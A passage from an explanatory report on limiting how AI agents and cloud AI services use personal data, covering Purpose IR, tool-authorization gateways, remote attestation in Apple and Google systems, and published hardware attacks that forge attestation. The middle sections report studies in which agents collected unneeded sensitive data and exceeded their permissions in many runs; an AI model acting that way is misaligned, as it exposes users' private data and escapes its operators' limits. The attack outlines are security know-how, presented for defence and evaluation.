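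A bigger problem for the companion is that Fides treats the language model as trusted. By default, it checks tool calls but doesn't restrict what text reaches the model. A company that wants protection from hackers can reasonably accept this. But the companion would want to check the company that runs the model, and that company receives the whole email.

Reader lists don't express purposes either. If the provider may read the email to move the booking, the provider is on the list, and the label doesn't limit what it does with the email afterwards. Fides accepts any labels that combine in a consistent way, so they could list purposes instead, as Byun's database labels do. If the email's label allowed booking and debugging, and a feedback record's label allowed both of those and training, anything made from the two would allow only booking and debugging. The program that exports data to the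 training set would find no "training" on the label and refuse to export it. The agent's note about insulin would inherit the restriction too, which would help with derived data. But this only works if every route into the training set has such a check.

### Purpose IR

An agent often has to read more than it needs to keep. It may have to read a sentence about insulin to find out that the room needs a refrigerator, but after that it only needs to keep the answer "yes". *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system built on this distinction. IR stands for intermediate representation, the form a program takes between what a person wrote and what the machine runs.

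Purpose IR turns the user's request into a small program that determines what the agent may carry forward from the data it reads. It protects what the paper calls reusable state, meaning the plans, summaries, memories and handoff messages that later steps or other agents use. A small language model reads only the request and proposes what information the task requires. Because it never sees the data, instructions hidden there can't influence it. Conventional code then turns the proposal into a graph and rejects it if the graph is malformed, for instance because it contains a loop.

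The graph has three kinds of node:

- An evidence leaf takes one specified item from the retrieved data. It can check whether something exists, count matching records, get a value or fill in a short structured diagnosis.
- A derived node combines results from earlier nodes and has no access to the original data.
- A sink marks what may leave the program, either as a value the agent can keep or as an action with fixed arguments.

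After the program runs, Purpose IR builds the agent's new state from the sinks alone. It leaves out the email's wording and any intermediate results that no sink includes. If the evidence is ambiguous, for example because the agent found two different booking numbers, the node stays unresolved and neither number enters the new state.

Chen and colleagues prove two properties of this design. One, release confinement, means that every fact in the reusable state comes out of a sink and traces back to information that the nodes feeding that sink had permission to use. A detail doesn't enter that state merely because it was in the same email as something the task needed.

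The other property is purpose noninterference. Let *O*₁ and *O*₂ be two versions of the retrieved data, let *C*(ℓ, *O*) be the result at leaf ℓ when the program runs on *O*, and let *F*(*O*) be the factual content of the reusable state. Then

if *C*(ℓ, *O*₁) = *C*(ℓ, *O*₂) for every leaf ℓ that feeds a sink, then *F*(*O*₁) = *F*(*O*₂).

If every question in the program has the same answer for two emails, the agent ends up with the same facts from either one. The proof works through the graph from the leaves to the sinks. If the leaves agree for both emails, so does every node that depends only on them, then the nodes that depend on those, and so on. This requires the program to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output.

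This property is narrower than the noninterference that Costa and colleagues rejected as impractical. The proof covers what the agent keeps, but not the agent's visible effects on the outside world.

### The hotel task as a program

The program below is one possible hand-compiled version of the request "Move my hotel booking to 11–13 December and keep the same room requirements." It assumes that Purpose IR's list of permitted information types includes the hotel items, since a leaf can only request types on that list.

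| Node | Operation | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get value | Email | Booking number |
| 2 | Get value | Email | Room type: double |
| 3 | Check existence | Email | Refrigerator requested: yes |
| 4 | Compose (also a sink) | Nodes 1–3 | Short booking record |
| 5 | Action (sink) | Node 4 and the new dates | Change request to the hotel |

The agent can keep the record from node 4 and use it in later steps. The record has no field for why the refrigerator is needed. If a second email were identical except that the refrigerator was for baby food, nodes 1 to 3 would give the same results for both emails, so by purpose noninterference the agent's state would be the same too. Someone who later read the agent's memory could see that the room needs a refrigerator, because the program deliberately keeps that, but couldn't tell which email it came from.

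All of this depends on the program being right. Suppose the small model had proposed "special request" as the item for node 3, with a line of text as its value. The compiler bars whole messages as items, but a short line such as "fridge for companion's insulin" could pass its checks. The mention of insulin would then go into the agent's memory, and both theorems would still hold, because the program authorised it. If the program instead left out node 3, the theorems would also hold, but the companion would arrive at a room without a refrigerator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are relative to the compiled program, and that only experiments can show how well the program matches what the user meant. The theorems also assume that the code reading the email extracts the right items and that the code building the new state copies only the sinks.

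Purpose IR can return to the original email to look for a missing value, so a copy of the email has to exist while the program runs. Somebody still has to delete that copy, along with any in the tool server's logs or a monitoring firm's traces.

### How well Purpose IR performed

The main experiment used 1,200 cases, split equally among LangGraph, CrewAI and MobileRun, three frameworks for building agents. Purpose IR kept unauthorised information out of the reusable state in 99.6 per cent of cases. It preserved the information the task needed in 83.3 per cent, and did both in the same percentage. The best alternative with high privacy, a version of Fides, did both in 55.8 per cent. With no protection, the agents preserved the task information in 80.5 per cent of cases but kept out unauthorised information in only 24.7 per cent.

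The margin over Fides probably overstates Purpose IR's advantage. Chen and colleagues built the Fides version themselves, using a very small model to inspect the data, and Microsoft designed Fides mainly to control tool calls. None of the 1,200 cases needed the more elaborate parts of the graph, and the scores stayed the same when the researchers replaced it with a flat list of permitted fields. Privacy depended on building the new state only from the sinks. Without that step, the privacy score dropped to 34.9 per cent.

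A separate set of 300 tasks did require combining several pieces of information, as the hotel task does. Purpose IR produced the right program for 194 of them with the small 0.8-billion-parameter model and for 288 with a 27-billion-parameter model. The hotel program has three leaves and two further stages, which puts it close to the hardest 30 tasks in the set. The small model got 12 of those 30 right, and the larger one got 22. The wrong programs were less useful, but none of them leaked anything in this test. Larger models would probably do better, but a deployer should read the programs before relying on them.

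Purpose IR was also tested on PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark of 493 scenarios that evaluates an agent's final action. Its actions were both private and helpful 77.3 per cent of the time, against 66.9 per cent for the next-best method. Purpose IR failed the privacy test in 66 scenarios and the Fides version in 20, but Fides was helpful in just 37.3 per cent of scenarios, compared with 90.1 per cent for Purpose IR. Most people would choose Purpose IR for a travel assistant, though a hospital might prefer the version with fewer privacy failures.

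### Agents that fetch too much

Purpose IR lets the agent decide which tools to use and what to fetch. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, measured how badly agents make that choice. They wrote 1,182 test cases with synthetic data and no attacker. For each case, they decided in advance what information the task required and checked that the agent could finish with only that information. In one case, the task requires two laboratory values. The agent can request only those two fields, or it can request every field and also receive the patient's home address and national identity number.

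All ten agents tested fetched sensitive information they didn't need, at rates ranging from 6.77 per cent of cases for Llama-3.2-3B to 51.95 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The Llama model's low rate is less impressive given that it completed only about 54 per cent of the tasks, the fewest of any agent. In general, agents that completed more tasks also over-collected more. Instructing five of the agents to respect privacy reduced over-collection somewhat, but each still did so at more than half its original rate.

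Later models don't look much better. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 648 tasks with tempting shortcuts that the agent had no permission to take. The most capable models exceeded their permissions in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, most often by collecting too much data. For about 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one run succeeded within the agent's permissions, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, the figures overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. In their own check of 20 tasks, only 70 per cent could be completed within the rules.

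If agents can't be relied on to restrain themselves, a separate program can restrict them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, June 2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its tools. It turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the records they may involve and the limits on their effects. For the hotel task, the certificate might allow the agent to read and update one booking. The gateway would then hide the tools for exporting and deleting data, and refuse an update to any other booking. A certificate can only narrow the permissions the company has already given the agent, so if the gateway misreads the request, the agent may keep too much access but can't gain more.

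The three language models that Zhu and Wang used to write certificates often misread requests. They identified the general kind of action in 73 to 85 per cent of test requests, but got the exact records right in only 18 to 58 per cent. In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous tasks, the system accepted 40 drafts of actions that went beyond the request. It carried out none of them, because such drafts wait for approval. But it also completed none of the 108 legitimate trials without review, and only 36 produced a usable draft. Stricter checks, applied afterwards to the same records, would have removed all 40 bad drafts and cut the usable ones from 36 to 15.

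Even a perfect certificate would not guarantee how the data is used later. Zhu and Wang write that theirs is "not proof that every downstream use of returned data satisfies a privacy purpose". The gateway can stop the agent from exporting the whole mailbox, but once a mail tool has returned the hotel email, the certificate can't stop an engineer from copying it into a training set. It also does little to keep the insulin detail from the agent if the tool can only return whole messages.

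### Binding an operator who runs the software

All of these tools run on machines the operator controls, and they assume that the operator wants them to work. Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude malicious server operators from the threats they consider. That assumption is fine for a travel company trying to control its own agent. The company can read the compiled programs, send test emails through the system and inspect what the agent remembers. As a result, it will probably store much less about its customers' companions and stop storing some things it never knew it had.

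The user and the companion can't do any of this. They see a changed booking whether or not the software ran. Zhu and Wang's gateway has a "shadow" mode, which records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The mode is meant for calibration before launch, but a company could advertise the gateway and leave it in that mode for a year, perhaps because enforcing the limits produced too many approval requests.

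The software gives an outsider something more definite to check than the promise "We use your data only to complete your task," which is hard to test. Anyone can read a five-node program and see that it doesn't keep the reason for the refrigerator. The outsider also needs evidence that the provider's machines ran that program, unmodified, on the real email, and that no other software on those machines made a copy. Providers can try to supply this evidence with remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running.

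## Attestation of the software that handles the data

With remote attestation, the user's phone checks the hardware's signed statement before sending the hotel email to the provider's server. The user still has to trust the maker of the chip that signs the statement, but no longer every engineer with a password.

The software usually runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its memory. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions of this. Inside the area, the email is unencrypted so that the model can work on it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks those methods can handle. So for now some machine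 has to process the insulin detail unencrypted, and a provider can at best offer evidence about what else that machine can do with it.

### How a phone checks a distant server

The check has four steps:

1. **Measure.** As the server starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. This fingerprint changes if even one byte of the software does.
2. **Sign.** The hardware signs the combined measurement with a private key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement also includes a public key that belongs to the running software.
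3. **Compare.** The phone checks the signature, then looks for the measurement on a list of approved values.
4. **Encrypt.** If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the email to the public key in the statement. Only the approved software can use the matching private key.

In a common design, the hardware combines the hashes into one running value:

*m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*c*ᵢ)).

Here *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th component to load, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone alters one component, every later value changes, and there is no known practical way to pick later components that restore the approved final value.

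The scheme is useless without the fourth step, which people tend to overlook. If the phone checked the statement and then sent the email over an ordinary connection, the operator could show the phone a genuine statement from one machine and receive the email on another.

Suppose the approved list contains only a program that books hotels and saves nothing. If an engineer adds a line of code that copies emails into a training folder, the program's measurement changes and the phone won't send it any data. But the provider could add the new version to the list. The protection therefore depends largely on who controls the list and whether outsiders can see what is on it.

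### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac to handle alone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for the system. The servers may use personal data only to fulfil the user's request, and may not keep it afterwards, "including via logging or for debugging". Technology rather than policy must enforce this. Staff must have no special access, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to single out one person's data. Finally, outside researchers must be able to verify all of this.

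This is about as close as any large company has come to writing purpose limitation into an engineering specification. It would allow only one of the five uses of the hotel email discussed earlier, the booking itself. An engineer could not open the email to find out why a booking failed.

Each server, which Apple calls a node, has a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the cryptographic keys. The node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and it can't load more while running. Apple left out the usual debugging tools and the remote shells that administrators normally use to log in to a server and inspect it.

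Apple also left general-purpose logging out of Private Cloud Compute. On an ordinary server, any program can write any text to a log. A Private Cloud Compute node can send out only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and reviewed. A field for response time, for example, can hold a number but not a sentence about insulin. In a privacy notice dated 14 September 2026, Apple says it may collect the approximate size of a request and its response, the features involved and the time taken, but nothing about the content.

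The same notice makes an exception for product improvement. If a user has agreed to share device analytics, Apple may use privacy-preserving techniques to learn about overall trends, including trends in the content its AI features process, to improve those features. Apple says it does this without collecting anyone's individual content. This is much less intrusive than reading emails to improve a product, but it still uses data for that purpose, and the companion has not agreed to it.

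The program that runs the model deletes a request's data when the request finishes, and the node periodically recycles the memory that such programs use. Any data that reaches the disk goes to a volume whose encryption keys the Secure Enclave generates afresh at every reboot and never saves, so nobody can decrypt that data after a restart.

The guarantee about the disk therefore takes effect when the node reboots, not when the request ends. If a bug wrote the hotel email to the volume at noon and the node restarted at midnight, the email would stay there for twelve hours. During that time, it would be protected only by the software giving nobody a way to read it.

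Apple publishes the measurement of every release in a transparency log. The log is public and append-only, and outsiders can detect a changed or removed entry. Phones send data only to nodes whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or once relevant updates are available, whichever comes first.

Because of that delay, a phone can send the email to software that nobody outside Apple has examined yet. A bad release could in principle run for up to three months before researchers obtained it. But Apple couldn't quietly withdraw the release's log entry and deny having run it. The log therefore works mainly as a deterrent, and a fairly strong one because Apple has staked much of its reputation on privacy.

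Apple also tries to hide who is asking. A relay run by another company conceals the phone's internet address, and only a small subset of nodes can read each request. These measures hide the information around the request, but the model still processes any personal details in the text, as the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* days after the announcement. In the hotel email, those details include the companion's name.

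### What outsiders have been able to confirm

Anyone with a suitable Mac can download the published releases and run them in a simulated node, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Researchers can check the log's consistency, modify the software and watch how it behaves. Apple has released source code for some important parts, including the program that filters outgoing logs. It pays up to $250,000 for an attack that gets users' request data from outside the protected area, and up to $1 million for one that runs arbitrary code remotely.

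The most detailed independent study is *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, by Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026). They reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs, confirmed that it uses Apple's published protocol, and built a tool to send their own requests to the live service. On the Macs they examined, asking for a summary of an email or a suggested reply sent the email to Apple's servers. The software determines in the background where to process a request, and users can't restrict it to the model on their own device.

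Between December 2025 and early March 2026, the researchers sent thousands of benchmark questions. The answers did not depend on earlier requests, as expected if the nodes keep nothing. This is weak evidence for non-retention, although the paper treats it as confirmation of the privacy claim. A server that saved every request to disk but never read the saved requests when answering would produce the same results.

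Their experiments with Apple's access tokens are more revealing. Each phone holds a long-lived token that shows it may use the service, and Apple's public source code includes a check of the token's signature. The researchers overwrote the signature with zeros and the live service still answered. They also reused "one-time" tokens between two and five times. Neither flaw exposes anyone's email, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token to send a request. But someone who had read the source code would have wrongly concluded that the live service was checking the signature.

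A setting could explain this. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, includes an entry on properties that Apple can configure while a node is running. If a setting can switch a check off, a verifier needs to know the settings as well as the code.

Dittmar and colleagues also complain that Apple's builds are not reproducible. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source code and get exactly the same bytes that the company runs, so researchers can inspect the source instead of the compiled program. Apple publishes only part of the source, and researchers can't rebuild the rest, so they have to study the compiled program. This is slow and makes a well-hidden flaw easier to miss.

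Trail of Bits raised a more basic objection. Apple makes the chips and effectively owns the keys behind the attestations, so a dishonest Apple could certify a fake node as running approved software. The transparency log would not reveal this, because the fake node would present a measurement that is in the log. Apple's answer is to have several teams cross-check the hardware when the servers are set up, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. In a report published by Apple (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young also examined management's assertion about its controls over the "Provisioning System" for the twelve months to April 2026. These checks make it harder to set up a fake node secretly, but the user still has to trust Apple and the people it hired.

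### The extension to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple began running some of this work on Google Cloud, including complex reasoning and tool use by agents. Requests like the hotel booking are therefore among the most likely to run on machines that Apple doesn't own. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new nodes combine NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors with an isolation feature called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip.

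Having several suppliers partly answers the objection about Apple's keys. Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so forging one company's signature isn't enough. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system.

Ordinary confidential computing treats the host, the software that manages the physical machine, as untrusted and relies on the chip to keep it from accessing the data. Apple doesn't think this is enough, partly because of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. It therefore demands the same transparency for the host as for the software that runs the model. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google built an open-source host system for this purpose.

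It is much less clear when all of this took effect. Apple wrote in June that the Google deployment would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over a summer preview, but didn't list the protections in place at the start. Data was already going to Google Cloud by 6 July, when Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* that iPhones had begun to ask users' permission and that the change had reached some iOS 26 apps.

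Apple had promised an updated security guide with details of the Google deployment later in the year. ConductAtlas (2026) captured a large revision of the guide on 7 July, but none of the new entries in the guide's table of contents mentions Google Cloud. Apple's September privacy notice doesn't mention it either, and repeats the promise that Private Cloud Compute retains nothing.

These documents state Apple's commitments but not when each took effect. In December 2026, a careful verifier could rely on Apple's statement that its devices trust only software Apple has approved, wherever the node is. Before relying on the two-vendor rule or the hardware ledger, the verifier would want to see the attestation of a live Google-hosted node. Apple has promised researchers access to such nodes through its bounty programme.

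Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), asked what happens if a government orders Google to hand over data in a case that Apple would have fought. If the full design is in place, Google has no key to the requests and could hand over only encrypted data. A government could instead order Apple to approve software that records requests. Phones wouldn't send anything to that software until its measurement was in the public log, so a secret order would at least leave a trace that researchers might notice. A provider that relies on a zero-data-retention contract could comply with a similar order without leaving any public sign.

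Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, has proposed a four-level scale for comparing such systems (Converge Digest, *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers*, 2026). Level 0 is for services that rely largely on policy, which would include most zero-data-retention contracts. Level 1 adds auditable, sealed-off environments, level 2 adds public verification and anonymity, and level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampering in the supply chain. The scale favours Apple, but the distinction between levels 1 and 2 is useful for assessing Google's service.

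### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has a comparable system called Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on its own chips for phone features. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it in 2025 at Google's request, and Anderson and colleagues wrote the public report.

The system uses the same components as Apple's but checks the server's software in a different place. The phone's software includes a Google public key. The matching private key is in Keystore, a Google service that decrypts requests for the servers that receive them. A receiving server must first prove to Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks across Google's network, that it is running the right software in genuine protected hardware. Borg Prime then issues a short-lived token, and Keystore decrypts only for a server with such a token.

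So Google compares the measurement with an approved value internally, and the user can't repeat the check. The phone accepts the key because it relies on Keystore and Borg Prime to work correctly.

Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a public ledger before the programs handle any traffic. Outsiders can use these to tell that a program has changed, but not what it does. An auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to trace a running program back to its source. Anderson and colleagues write that, in effect, only Google and the auditors it admits could verify whether anyone had compromised the service. This was the case in November 2025, when Google said later releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* describes the NCC review as "a foundational step" towards deeper verification.

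Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They assessed the overall architecture, the encrypted connection between phone and server, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the internal transparency log, the handling of crashes, and the rules about which other Google services the programs may contact. They did not assess:

- the AMD-based platform that isolates the protected areas
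- the phone apps that use the service
- the implementation of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's own servers

The AMD platform is a big omission, because everything else depends on the isolation it provides.

Some of the review within its scope also relied on Google's word. Google said that only three programs handle raw user data, and the reviewers couldn't feasibly check whether the data reached any others. They watched over a shared screen as the three programs crashed, and saw no copy of memory appear. They reviewed more than 370 permitted connections to other services, but only lightly and with little background on what each service did. Google's team acknowledges that a malicious program could ignore the rules on which connections are permitted.

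The review produced eleven findings, none rated above medium risk. Two of the three medium-risk flaws would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory. The third was a timing attack that could link a request to a user by comparing the time the phone authenticated and the time the request arrived. Google replied that the volume of other people's traffic makes such matching difficult in practice.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, Google could have Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that sends a copy of each request elsewhere. The reviewers think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because Google designs and builds the chips that run the model.

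That is a good result for a user worried about a rogue administrator. It helps less if the user wants to know whether Google itself is keeping its promise, which is the harder question for purpose limitation. Apple could abuse its position too, but its phones check a public log and anyone can download the software, so abuse would be more likely to be discovered. Whether Google has since closed this gap depends on how much of its roadmap it has delivered.

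### Keys that open data only for approved programs

In both systems, the provider's software determines what happens to the email after a server decrypts it. Confidential federated computation, which Google developed to compute statistics from many phones, gives finer control. Each phone encrypts its data under a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, holds the decryption key and releases it only to a program whose attestation matches the policy.

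Let *P* be the set of approved measurements, and let the policy allow the program with measurement *m* to run at most *N*ₘ times on the data. If it has run *n*ₘ times so far, the service releases the key only when

*m* ∈ *P* and *n*ₘ < *N*ₘ.

Programs can form a chain, with each step's output encrypted for the next approved step. Only the final result leaves the chain unencrypted, typically as a total with random noise added to hide each person's contribution. Google has used this method to discover new words that people type, and it told NCC Group that the binaries are open to public inspection.

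For the hotel email, the policy might list a booking program and a program that counts misread check-in dates. A program that loads data into a training set is not on the list, so it gets no key, even if the training team has a complete copy of the encrypted email. This is the closest thing so far to a purpose limit that cryptography enforces. The labels from the previous section work only if every route into the training set has a check, whereas encrypted data stays unreadable even if somebody forgets to check a route.

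The cryptography enforces whatever policy it is given, though. If someone added a training program to the list, or a vaguely named "improvement" program that does many different things, the key service would still release the key to it. The ICO's warning about broad purposes applies here too. A verifier has to read the policy and the programs it lists, and find out who can change them.

The method also suits statistics better than individual tasks. A count of misread dates can wait until a thousand phones have reported, and nobody needs to see the individual emails. An agent changing a couple's hotel booking has to produce a readable result about that couple, and adding noise to it could prevent the hotel from finding their reservation.

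### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies software but does not show that the software is correct. If the approved booking program has a bug that copies part of an email into an error message, every server running it will still produce a valid attestation.

NCC Group found a small example of this risk in Google's crash investigation tool, which let developers see programs' error output, including any user data that had got into it. Google replied that whenever user data is involved, its systems strip out all text that isn't fixed in the program's source code. It has automated tests for this but said it could not rule out bugs. The reviewers saw no sensitive data in the output and rated the finding as informational. The attestation would be valid whether or not the stripping worked, so someone also has to examine the code.

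Trail of Bits noted that Apple's no-retention claim can hold if the servers only run finished models, but not if they also train new ones, because a trained model retains data in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A training program would still retain something of the email even if attestation confirmed that the servers were running exactly that program. Apple's account of the system describes only inference, meaning running a finished model.

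Attestation can still support a promise not to train. If the approved software can send the email out of the protected area only in the reply, no training team can obtain it from there. But attestation provides no evidence about copies the company obtained another way, such as through a mail service it runs or a conversation the user submitted as feedback.

### The hotel email leaves the protected area

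Agents make attestation harder because they do much of their work outside any one server. According to ConductAtlas, Apple's revised guide has entries on an agent that coordinates tools across nodes and a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps limited information between requests over a persistent connection. An agent booking a hotel from an email, for example, has to keep the email long enough to finish the booking. But Apple originally promised to keep nothing after returning the response, and for a twelve-step task it matters a good deal whether "the response" means the reply to each step or the end of the whole task.

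Suppose the user asks an iPhone to move the booking, and the phone sends the email to a Private Cloud Compute node. The node works out the new dates and the need for a refrigerator. The agent then contacts a booking website.

| Where the data goes | Who there could read the insulin detail | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| The relay | Nobody; the relay sees the phone's address and encrypted data | That the phone encrypted the request |
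| Apple's load balancer | Nobody; it sees only what it needs to route the request | The same |
| The node | The approved software, while it works | The attestation, the public log and the published software |
| A search service | Its staff, if the agent puts the detail in a query | The service's terms |
| The booking website | Its staff, if the agent includes the detail | The website's terms |

The protection ends when the data leaves the node. When Apple's assistant, Siri, interacts with an outside app or service for a user, the provider's terms and privacy policy apply, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. The node's attestation remains valid even if the booking website keeps the request for years, sends it to a monitoring firm or trains a model on it.

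Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session for developers, explains that an app can use the same programming interface to send data either to Private Cloud Compute or to a model from another company, such as Anthropic or Google. The guarantees apply only to data sent to Private Cloud Compute. Developers have to tell users when data goes to another company's model, because the app may behave the same either way.

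Users can get some idea of where their requests went. If the user turns the feature on, an Apple device can keep a report of the requests it sends to Private Cloud Compute and to supported outside extensions, and the user can export the report as a file. The companion can't see the report because it is on someone else's phone.

With private information retrieval, a device can look up an entry in a database outside the boundary without revealing to the server which entry it fetched. Apple uses this for some features. The technique works for lookups in a prepared collection, but not for a booking change, because the hotel can't hold a room for dates it doesn't know.

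Attestation covers even less for the travel company from earlier, which runs its own agent on a rented model. If only the model provider's servers are attested, the user learns nothing about the tool server's logs, the transcript in the travel company's database or the debugging traces at a monitoring firm. The company could also move its agent software into protected hardware and require attestation from any tool that receives personal data. A large booking website might eventually agree to provide it, but a family-run hotel with a shared inbox won't.

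With those tools, the practical protection is to send less data. A program like the five-node example in the previous section could send the booking website the dates and the request for a refrigerator but leave out the insulin, which isn't needed for the booking. The hotel already knows about the insulin because it wrote the email. Attestation could show that the server was running that program.

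## Attacks on the hardware that attestation relies on

A bank that rents a protected server mostly worries about hackers, other customers and the occasional corrupt technician, because it can usually assume that the cloud company has no use for its ledgers. Someone checking a promise about what data will be used for can't assume that nobody hostile will touch the hardware, because the provider under suspicion often owns the machine or rents it from a partner. That provider hires the guards, controls access to the racks and may want to train on the hotel email.

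### Three attacks on server memory

A protected server encrypts what it writes to its memory modules. In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that get around this encryption. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the lack of randomness in the encryption. If *k* is the chip's key, *a* a memory address and *x* the data, the memory module receives

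*c* = *E*ₖ(*a*, *x*).

The same data at the same address always produces the same *c*. Someone who records the traffic can spot repeats, match them to known values and eventually recover a secret key the processor is using. Intel's earlier protection for PCs varied the encryption with every write, so it resisted this kind of attack, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). Intel dropped that protection in its server chips as the amount of memory they could encrypt grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

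WireTap broke Intel's SGX protection technology on servers that use DDR4, an older type of memory. The parts cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM also works only on DDR4, but it affects both Intel and AMD servers and redirects memory addresses, whereas WireTap only observes memory traffic. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack costs less than 50 euros and can leave no trace.

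TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, again for under $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. On AMD's Zen 5 server chips, the researchers recovered a signing key from software running inside the protected area.

Most damagingly, Chuang and colleagues stole an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date security. With that key, they could sign a report containing any measurement they liked, on a computer with no protection. A phone that relied only on Intel's signature and the approved measurement would send the hotel email to that computer. An attacker needs to open only one genuine server, which could be in a garage, and can then use its key to vouch for fake servers elsewhere.

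The stolen key also undermines protection for NVIDIA's graphics chips (GPUs), which run many AI models. A verifier normally checks a report from the processor together with one from the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and, without needing to steal a key from the GPU, passed off a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model without any hardware protection, and it passed NVIDIA's attestation.

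### Attacks published in 2026

The protected memory in these servers also lacks freshness, a guarantee that the processor is reading the latest version of its data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how to exploit this with a $159 interposer that drops chosen writes to memory. For example, if a program overwrote the hotel email with zeros and the interposer dropped that write, the email would still be in memory.

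The researchers broke TDX, the Intel technology in Apple's Google-hosted nodes, in two ways. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program, so the hardware signed a false report. They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, copied its memory unencrypted and restored the original settings. For the hotel email, the second attack is worse in one respect, because the attestation is genuine and the phone has nothing false to detect. An optional stricter mode of TDX blocks the debugging attack but not the forged measurement.

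DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker needs brief physical access once, to install the interposer, and then works entirely through software.

Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, made public in November, don't need an interposer. One of them, Mior, interferes with the server's start-up so that part of a table of memory permissions stays unset. The ETH Zurich researchers who developed it could then read and change a protected machine's memory, and they succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They also made a malicious virtual machine present the measurement of a harmless one. Mior requires control of the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware), the hypervisor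 (the software that runs the virtual machines) and an attached device such as a graphics card, all of which a data centre's operator controls.

The Skyfall attack, from ETH Zurich and Google, requires only control of the hypervisor. In a test, its developers recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected machine, but they had modified the machine to pause at a moment that suited the attack.

| Attack | Made public | Access needed | Technologies affected |
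|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | One brief visit, then software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | AMD SEV-SNP |
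| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP |

AMD is fixing the last two. It lists firmware for Mior and microcode (low-level processor instructions) for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. It planned to send server makers the platform updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers have to get these updates from their server maker, so some machines are probably still exposed in early December.

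A firmware update may not restore trust in a chip whose root secret has already leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract this secret, the seed from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with a chip's seed can sign as that chip and claim that its firmware is current.

The 2025 interposer attacks have no comparable fix. Intel has indicated that new microcode can't change how existing chips encrypt memory, so a full fix requires new processors. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to stay viable for the foreseeable future.

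### Whether physical attacks are "out of scope"

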